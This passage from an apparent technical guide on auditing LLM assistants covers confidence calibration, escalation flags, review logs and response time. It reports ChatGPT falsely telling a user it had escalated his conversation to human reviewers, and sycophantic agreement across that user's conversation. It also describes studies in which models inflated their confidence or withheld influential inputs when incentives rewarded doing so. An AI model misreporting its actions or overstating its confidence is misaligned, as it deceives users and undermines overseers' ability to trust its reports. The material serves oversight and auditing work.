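| Binning | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.232 |

Binning the exam scores was worse than not correcting them. The choice of method may matter less with more data. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that, for models that revise program code, replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Platt scaling seems a sensible default for a bank with a few hundred reviewed answers.

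The bank should store the corrected score beside the raw one and record which version of the correction produced it. In one of Shen's cases, a Qwen model gave 90% confidence to a wrong answer about domestic-violence law. The correction lowered this to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% threshold, so the system deferred to a person. An auditor who saw only the raw 90% would not understand why the case went to a person.

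### What a correction leaves unchanged

The AUROC in the bank's test is 0.70 both before and after the correction, because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers. Shen proves more generally that if a correction always gives a higher raw score a higher corrected score, a threshold on the raw score can split the answers in every way that a threshold on the corrected score can.

The correction can still change which answers the bank sends to staff. It sends them only answers that score below 70%, and the 200 less confident answers scored exactly 70%, so none were sent. After the correction they score 55%, so all of them go to staff, who see 90 of the 170 wrong answers. The other 80 still reach customers. Raising the threshold on the raw score to 80% would have had the same result, but the corrected score is easier to interpret, because a corrected 70% means roughly a 70% chance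 of being right.

The same limit is much more severe for the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied. Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-hunting prompt reached, but their AUROC was only 0.58. Such estimates can still become almost perfectly calibrated because the correction pulls nearly all of them towards the overall success rate, which was 35%.

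The 0.01 may also understate the error somewhat, since the paper mentions no separate tasks for testing the correction. Even if the figure is accurate, the corrected scores would help an auditor estimate how many of the 100 attempts had failed but give almost no help in finding them. An auditor who sees a low ECE in a supplier's report should therefore ask whether the supplier applied a correction and what the AUROC was.

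### When a correction expires

A correction is specific to one model and one kind of question. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The science setting leaves a stated 95% at 95%, while the TruthfulQA setting lowers it to 58%. If the bank fitted its correction to questions about standard fixed-rate loans and then opened the assistant to self-employed applicants, the corrected scores could be badly wrong from the first day.

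A correction fitted to one model can make another model's confidence scores much worse. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, corrected scores based on token probabilities for maths problems. When they fitted Platt scaling to a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model on the same problems, the ECE rose by 0.66. Applying Llama's correction to Qwen barely changed the ECE. Direction also mattered when they moved a correction between easy and hard problems. For Llama, a correction fitted to easy problems helped on hard ones, but one fitted to hard problems raised the ECE on easy ones by about 0.2. Operators have no good way to know beforehand whether a correction will transfer, so they should refit it when the model or the difficulty of the problems changes.

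Ma and colleagues found that refitting with only 50 marked examples brought substantial improvement. Fewer were enough for harder problems, because these exposed more confident mistakes. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, 50 random answers would include only two or three wrong ones, so the bank would need a larger sample.

The bank can use the version fields in the output record to see when to refit its correction, unless the supplier changes the model without changing its name. The bank should therefore test its current correction against freshly reviewed answers every month, even if the log shows no change.

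A correction can also be wrong from the start if the bank learns the outcomes of only some answers. Suppose the assistant gives 80,000 answers a month at 95% confidence, and 72,000 of them (90%) are right. Underwriters review only the answers that customers complain about, which are 5% of the wrong answers and 0.1% of the right ones. They therefore see 400 wrong answers and 72 right ones. A correction fitted to these would lower the confidence score from 95% to about 15%, when it should be 90%.

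Escalation can create the opposite gap, leaving the bank with no outcomes for low-confidence answers. If a loan officer takes over every such case and writes a new answer, nobody checks whether the assistant's draft was correct. Reviewing a random sample of all the assistant's answers, including drafts that officers replaced, avoids both problems.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess then costs nothing, however confident the model claims to be. To change this, they can add a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If the true chance is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

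$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the average penalty is lowest when $q = p$. With a true chance of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.36 for 95%. Squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, it would average 0.48 for a stated confidence of 60% and only 0.40 for 100%, which would reward exaggeration.

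The Brier score has a loophole when it is the only reward: a model can earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the usual reward for being right. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

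$$R = y - (q-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, less than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

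Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked facts it needed. The ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with training for correctness alone, while accuracy was about the same (62% and 63%). In a separate training run on maths problems, the ECEs were 0.10 and 0.26.

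Unlike a correction, RLCR also improved the ranking. On the questions with missing paragraphs, its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model trained only for correctness. Prompting that model to reason about its uncertainty had little effect on calibration, with an ECE of 0.34. But RLCR helped less on unfamiliar material. Across six other question sets, its ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but far from reliable. A bank whose supplier advertises this kind of training would still need its own reviewed answers.

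### Training agents on the final outcome

For an agent, the useful prediction is whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a Qwen agent state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, and rewarded each statement based on how the attempt ended. Over 120 rounds, the agent tried four tasks per round, six times each.

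With four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ranking of steps by confidence improved less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while a control version rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%.

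Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task. After training, the agent's confidence was better at separating tasks it could solve from tasks it couldn't, but did not clearly improve at separating good attempts from bad ones. In a second environment, a text adventure, early confidence did get better at separating good attempts from bad. The March complaint involved a bad attempt at a question the assistant could normally handle, in which the affordability check timed out. Training of this kind might lower the assistant's confidence on hard applications without lowering it when the check times out.

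### Training without examples of low confidence

A reward can only influence the confidence levels that a model outputs during training, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" is almost never rewarded for doing so when 30% is right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open-weight models and found that fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong.

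As a Qwen model was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, and its confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Across eight maths benchmarks, though, the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original.

The researchers add a round of training on examples before the training with rewards. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples at every target level. This lowered RLCR's average ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18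 on general questions.

Cacioli had already run into the same problem with a small Gemma model. Before any evaluation, Cacioli registered a plan to train the model to state a confidence that matched the share of its ten sampled answers that were right. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, the training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

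In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the excluded questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.774, although accuracy again fell to about 50%. The model's confidence scores were now all either 5% or 95%, and its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% at 95%. A binning correction could repair those levels, so training and correction can complement each other. This result is exploratory and needs repeating. The failure is still relevant to the bank, which would probably produce the same lopsided data if it fine-tuned its assistant only on transcripts that underwriters had approved.

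### Scores that decide which answers get reviewed

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty applies only if someone eventually checks every answer, or at least if the stated confidence has no effect on which answers they check. The bank's threshold violates that condition. Suppose underwriters mark every answer with a stated confidence below 70% and none at or above it, and the bank trains the assistant on their verdicts. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the assistant receives an average penalty of 0.25 if it states 50%, but no penalty if it states 70%, because the underwriters don't check the answer.

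Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a related situation, in which an agent earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. The user sees the agent's reported confidence before deciding and learns the result only after handing over the task. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed the agent was honest, a failure after a confident claim would look like bad luck, so an occasional bluff would not harm the agent's reputation.

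They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true chance of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This is evidence that a model can inflate its confidence when given an incentive to, but not that deployed assistants do so. The bank's assistant earns no fees, so it doesn't have that incentive.

A model with fixed weights does not adapt to the review rule, but people's changes to the system can inflate its confidence scores. An engineer who tries several elicitation prompts and keeps the one with the fewest escalations will favour prompts that inflate the scores. Retraining on reviewed cases can have the same effect.

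Random checks are part of the solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models' reports of which inputs had influenced an answer. Checkers with a limited budget looked mostly at the inputs a model rated as important, which rewarded the model for rating nothing as important. Reserving some checks for inputs chosen regardless of the report made honest reporting the better-rewarded strategy. When told the rewards explicitly, five commercial models switched almost completely between withholding the influential inputs and reporting them truthfully as the rule changed.

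For the bank, a few random checks would not be enough by themselves. If underwriters marked 5% of the answers at or above 70%, overstating a 50% chance as 70% would bring an average penalty of 0.0145, still far less than the 0.25 for reporting 50%. The bank would have to count each random check 20 times in the training reward, so that it also represented the 19 similar answers that nobody marked. The average penalty for overstating would then be 0.29, more than the penalty for reporting 50%.

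## Escalation flags and what happens after one is raised

The software did not flag the mortgage assistant's bad advice in March, but a flag alone might not have been enough. Someone would have had to receive it, read the case, disagree with the assistant and correct the answer before the customer relied on it. A log that records only the flag does not show whether any of these steps happened.

### Four kinds of trigger

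A trigger is whatever causes the software to raise the flag. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier, or a request from the model or the user.

A fixed rule is a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as "send every question about a loan above 500,000 to staff". An auditor can check that the rule worked by rerunning it on the stored records. The rule will miss cases its author did not foresee, such as a customer who types "over half a million". The bank's confidence threshold is also a fixed rule, but rerunning it does not show whether the confidence score was right.

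The bank might use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to detect customers in financial difficulty. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and its recall is the share of real problems that it flags. If 125 customers a month are in difficulty and the classifier flags 500 conversations, 100 of them correctly, its precision is 20% and its recall is 80%. Reviewers learn the precision as they work through the flags, but to measure recall they also have to check conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

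The model itself requests a handover by calling a tool, and the scaffolding logs the call. Changing the model or its prompt can affect both how often the model calls the tool and whether it does so in the right cases.

A customer can ask for a person by pressing a button or by typing. A button press is easy to log, but a rule, a classifier or the assistant itself has to recognise a typed request first, and any of them can miss it.

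The sample record has a single trigger field, which is too little when two triggers fire on the same answer. A list works better:

```json
"escalation": {
  "check_ran": true,
  "flag": true,
  "triggers": [
    {"type": "rule", "name": "confidence_below_threshold",
     "version": "r-12", "score": 0.64, "threshold": 0.70},
    {"type": "user_request", "name": "typed_request",
     "version": "u-3"}
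  ]
}
```

Counting flags by type matters because the total can stay the same while its parts change. Suppose the bank records 2,000 flags in April: 1,100 from the model's requests, 300 from customers' requests and 600 from rules and classifiers. In May the total is again 2,000, but 500 come from the model, 900 from customers and 600 from rules and classifiers. Customers have probably started asking for help that the assistant used to offer.

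### When a review is worth its cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive an escalation threshold from two costs. Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of having a person review an answer, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong answer that goes out, and $p$ the probability that the answer is right. An unreviewed answer costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. A review always costs $c_\ell$. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

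$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Suppose a review takes five minutes of a loan officer's time, which costs the bank 4 dollars, and a wrong answer costs 40 dollars on average in complaints and corrections. The threshold is then $1 - 4/40 = 0.90$. An unreviewed answer with an 85% chance of being right would cost 6 dollars on average, so the review is worth paying for. At 95%, the average cost would be 2 dollars, which is less than the cost of the review.

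The bank's existing threshold of 0.70 would be correct only if a wrong answer cost about 13 dollars. Raising it to 0.90 would not by itself have stopped the March answer, because its raw score was exactly 0.90. With the Platt correction described earlier, the score would have been 0.82, below the new threshold, and a loan officer would have seen the case.

The rule assumes that the score is the true probability that an answer is correct. If the assistant's confidence is always 10 points too high, a threshold of 0.90 escalates only answers whose true probability is below 0.80. Answers between 0.80 and 0.90 go out unreviewed. If there are 6,000 of these a month, with an average probability of 0.85, each costs 6 dollars on average instead of 4, and the bank wastes 12,000 dollars a month.

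DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost also rises when confidence is biased too low. If it were 10 points too low, the bank would review every answer not certain to be right. With 60,000 answers a month whose true chance of being right is between 0.90 and 1, averaging 0.95, it would spend 4 dollars reviewing each one to avoid an average loss of 2 dollars, wasting 120,000 dollars a month. Underconfidence would cost this bank ten times as much as overconfidence, because far more of its answers lie above the threshold than just below it.

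The rule also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption, for a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, a review costs $c_\ell + (1-q)\,c_w$, and the threshold at the end of an answer becomes

$$p < q - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The arithmetic is the same for a human reviewer. The bank's loan officers are right 96% of the time, which lowers its threshold to 0.86. If overwork reduced their accuracy to 80%, the threshold would fall to 0.70, because they would be less likely to improve on an answer that was already fairly reliable.

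The weakest part of the calculation is its use of a single average cost. A wrong answer about branch opening hours costs almost nothing, while an unsuitable mortgage might cost 4,000 dollars, which would put the threshold at 0.999 and send almost every recommendation to staff. The bank would do better with a separate threshold for each type of question.

### Where models draw the line themselves

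The model calls the handover tool according to an implicit threshold that nobody at the bank has chosen. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this kind of threshold in eight models, two from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved an application, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

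In each test, the model first read a case with a hint, such as "91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved", and predicted the outcome. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The hint gave the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, so the researchers could compare the model's choices at different levels of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

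| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The two OpenAI models are 38 points apart, so a bank that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else might eliminate most of its handovers. The straight line is a crude summary, though, because for several models the escalation rate did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

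The researchers then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. They took this estimate to be the hinted accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy. This result agrees with the studies of stated confidence, and it is separate evidence of overconfidence because it is based on what the models did.

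Averages hid large errors here too. GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time, close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. Overconfidence also did not make a model less willing to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time and still had one of the two highest thresholds. A bank therefore has to measure a model's willingness to escalate separately from its calibration.

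The six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time on a fifth set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju see this as a sensible response to uncertainty. But for most models the rates were similar with and without the hint, so these models may have escalated because of the subject rather than their chance of being right.

Two of the models were also tested on whether instructions could change their escalation threshold. They were told in the prompt that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

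| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone improved Qwen's predictions but did not help overall, because Qwen also escalated less. With both changes, the models did much better but still made the more expensive choice in 13% to 21% of cases. The runs with reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so these figures are less certain than the others.

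Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy from the hint to calculate the expected cost of a mistake, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. Its share of right choices on the hotel and loan cases fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation.

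So the training taught the model to do the calculation but not to estimate its own chance of being right. The bank's log could provide that estimate. If underwriters have approved 72% of the assistant's past answers to self-employed applicants, the scaffolding can put that figure into the prompt whenever one asks a question. The tests were all yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, so nobody knows how well this would work for several paragraphs of advice.

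### Handing over before the answer is finished

Shaikh studied a system that can switch from a small model to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model starts writing, and at each step software uses the token probabilities to update an estimate of whether the finished answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software stops the small model and gives the larger one the task and the text so far.

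Shaikh tried this on 257 short programming tasks with two Qwen models. The small model solved 62.3% of them alone and the large one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the large model, on average when the small model was 29% of the way through. It solved 74.7% of all the tasks and produced 2% fewer tokens than the small model did alone. A system that waited for the small model to finish before deciding whether to hand over a task needed 41% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. Token counts understate the computation both systems use, because each token from the large model takes more computation to produce.

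Early handovers rely on weaker evidence. The estimate had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer, no better than chance, and reached 0.76 only by the end. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. Escalation at the bank would likewise leave some errors uncorrected if loan officers checked the assistant's answers against the same outdated policy document that the assistant had used.

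The escalation rate can fall even as a system becomes less accurate. In a simulation in the paper, Shaikh made some failures look like successes to the software, as they would if a model were confidently wrong. As the share of disguised failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who saw only the escalation rate might conclude that the system needed less help.

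The real test covered one pair of small models and one type of task. The method also needs token probabilities while the model is writing, so many operators that rely on a commercial supplier can't use it.

### From flag to action

After the software raises a flag, the case still has to reach someone, who has to read it, make a decision and carry it out. The bank should record the time, the person or system responsible and the reason at each stage. An invented case from April might look like this:

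| Stage | Time | Person or system | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 14:02:11 | Escalation software | Confidence 0.64, below 0.70 |
| Delivered | 14:02:13 | Mortgage review queue | Queue accepted the case |
| Read | 14:41:50 | Loan officer 7 | Opened the question, draft and affordability check |
| Decided | 14:46:20 | Loan officer 7 | Unsuitable: draft counted a bonus as salary |
| Acted on | 14:52:05 | Loan officer 7 | Sent the customer a corrected answer |

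The case took 50 minutes, including almost 40 in the queue and four and a half with the loan officer. To respond faster, the bank would need more reviewers or fewer flags, since hurrying the officer could save only a few minutes. A record with just the first and last times would not show that most of the delay was in the queue.

The record also needs to show whether the software held the draft back. If it did, the customer waited 50 minutes for a correct answer, but if the software had already sent the draft, the customer could have acted on a wrong answer during that time.

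Each stage can fail without leaving an error message. The software may send flags to the queue of a team the bank has disbanded. An officer may open a case and get called away, or decide that an answer is wrong and assume that a colleague will tell the customer. Some ticketing systems automatically close a case after a few days. If they mark it "closed", as an officer would mark a resolved case, an auditor will count neglected cases as resolved. The bank should use a different value, such as "expired", for cases that nobody decided.

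Officers should record their reason for rejecting an answer by choosing from a short list of codes, so that an analyst can count how often income was the reason. A free-text note can hold the details.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with similar stages for violent content on ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then assess it in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for closer review. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

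### What review times can reveal

The log includes the measured time between an officer opening a case and deciding it, which can reveal reviews that did not really take place. The 212-token answer in the sample record is about 160 words long and takes 40 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. An officer who approved it eight seconds after opening it cannot have read it through, let alone checked the customer's income.

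A long review time proves much less than a short one, because the officer may have been on the phone. A fast approval may also be innocent, since an officer might read several cases in a preview pane before approving them one after another, or recognise a standard answer at a glance. Approvals will also usually be quicker than rejections because the officer has to write something when rejecting a case.

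The bank can check whether fast approvals are reliable by having a second officer review some of them, along with some slower ones. If the second officer rejects 9% of the answers approved in under 20 seconds and 3% of those that took longer, the fast reviews let through bad answers at three times the rate. The bank then has a reason to act besides the review times themselves. It should compare reviews of similar questions, because officers may be fast on easy cases and slow on hard ones, which would hide part of the difference.

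Overload is one cause of hasty reviews. If 12,000 of the bank's answers a month scored below 0.90, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time officers. With three officers, either half the flags would go unread or each case would get two and a half minutes. An analyst can check for this by plotting review time against queue length. If officers take five minutes when ten cases are waiting and one minute when 200 are, the queue is affecting their decisions.

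With only three officers, the bank should lower the threshold until about 6,000 cases a month fall below it. The officers can then spend the full five minutes on the answers most likely to be wrong. The 4 dollars in the cost rule is the price of an officer's time, assuming more time is available. When it isn't, reviewing an extra case also means skipping another that may have needed the review more.

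There is little public evidence about real review teams. OpenAI's description of its process doesn't include review times or the number of cases per reviewer, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff have enough time. The clearest published account of a flag going wrong comes from a user who gave his transcripts and emails to a researcher.

### The escalation that ChatGPT could not make

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later analysed the transcript of more than a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that the discovery was false and wanted OpenAI to know.

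Brooks wrote that someone needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks doubted this, it said that his language had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later, Brooks asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT replied that there were several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review.

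ChatGPT could not do any of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that the chatbot had no way to start a human review and could not see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Adler contacted the company because the replies were so insistent that he wondered whether it had added the feature since he left. A customer who had never worked at OpenAI would have had little reason to doubt the replies.

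Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He wrote back that he was reporting harm and asked the team to escalate his report to the safety or legal department. The next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, but had no more success. Adler found no sign that the reports had reached anyone with the power to act on them, though he acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped to help users in crisis.

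If a log had only a single "escalation requested" field, a promise to escalate with no escalation event recorded would look the same as a genuine user request that reached a person but went no further.

A classifier might have caught the problem much earlier. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

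Adler ran these classifiers months after the conversation, so the results do not show that OpenAI had received a warning at the time. Landymore notes that the company had not said whether it used them on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Even an accurate classifier cannot prompt a response if its flags are not delivered to a review queue.

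The percentages also need to be compared with those from ordinary conversations, because Adler chose this one for having gone badly wrong. If the same classifiers found unwavering agreement in 70% of messages in ordinary conversations, 85% would hardly stand out, and flagging every such message would give reviewers too many to check. An operator would first need to run the classifier on a random sample of conversations. The operator would probably also do better to count agreeable messages over a whole conversation, since agreement that is harmless in one message is harmful over several hundred in a row.

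OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly.

An analyst at the bank can check the log for the same fault by searching the stored answers for phrases such as "I've passed this to a colleague" and looking for a handover call in the same trace. If 400 answers in a month contain such a phrase and only 370 have a matching call, 30 customers are waiting to hear from a colleague who was never notified.

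### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of OpenAI, described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

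An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and the case went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a policy violation. It did not contact the police because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

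The detection system had therefore worked, and the outcome depended on the criterion applied by the people who read the case. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

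To judge the June decision, an investigator would need the criteria in force that month, the messages the reviewers saw and the reason they recorded. O'Leary reports the outcome and the general criterion, but not how many people reviewed the account, how long they took or whether they disagreed.

The letter says that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work may have started before the shooting. It does not mention re-examining accounts that the company had already banned under the old criteria. An operator that changes its criteria can search its closed cases for decisions that would now be different, if it stored the criteria version and the reason with each decision. Nobody can know whether a referral in this case would have prevented the attack.

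The shooter got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. A log would have shown the first account as a closed case with the action completed, so an operator has to check again later to learn whether an action worked. O'Leary committed OpenAI to strengthening its system for detecting returning users, periodically reviewing the thresholds of its automated detection, and setting up a direct contact with Canadian police.

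In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

OpenAI has since added measures that take effect before any referral. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user appears fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such conversations. These actions need their own records, including the trigger and the classifier's version, because a user who appeals will want to know what caused them.

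OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. Looser criteria should produce more referrals, including more about people who would never have harmed anyone, and each of those reduces someone's privacy and takes up police time. The number of referrals does not show how many were justified or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

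Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. A judge has ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, due on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Passages with practical advice on weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. Whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision depends partly on how many of the conversations they had available in June 2025.

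## What response time can and cannot show

In the sample record, the response time of the March answer is 3.36 seconds. Response time is measured, so it is easier to check than the model's confidence, but it can be hard to interpret because very different causes can produce the same value.

### Where the seconds go

A request first waits until the supplier's server is free. The server then processes the whole prompt, a step that engineers call prefill, and generates the answer one token at a time. For a single model call, the total time is

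$$T = t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{prompt}} + n \times t_{\text{token}}$$

where $n$ is the number of output tokens and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the average time for each. Suppose the bank tests a slower model than the one in the sample record. A request waits 0.3 seconds, the prompt takes 0.5 seconds, and the answer has 400 tokens at 0.02 seconds each (all invented figures):

$$0.3 + 0.5 + 400 \times 0.02 = 8.8 \text{ seconds}$$

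If the bank streams the answer, which means showing the text as it arrives, the customer can start reading after about 0.8 seconds.

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its answer, and suppliers often hide them. If the model generates 900 hidden reasoning tokens, the total response time rises by 18 seconds to 26.8 seconds. The customer looks at a blank screen for 18.8 seconds instead of 0.8. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for the first token of an answer.

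An analyst who overlooks hidden tokens can also wrongly conclude that the model has become three times slower. Dividing 26.8 seconds by the 400 visible tokens gives 0.067 seconds per token. Subtracting the first 0.8 seconds and dividing by all 1,300 tokens gives 0.02 seconds per token, the same speed as before.

### OpenTelemetry's timing metrics

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines separate measurements for the client, which here is the bank's software, and for the server that runs the model:

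| Metric | Measured by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Operation duration | Client | The whole call |
| Time to first chunk | Client | From sending the request to receiving the first piece of a streamed response |
| Time per output chunk | Client | The gap between one piece and the next |
| Request duration | Server | The whole request, up to the last token |
| Time to first token | Server | Mostly queueing and processing the prompt |
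| Time per output token | Server | The remaining time, divided by the remaining tokens |

Only the operation duration is required. A bank that buys access to a model usually has only client-side measurements, which include network time.

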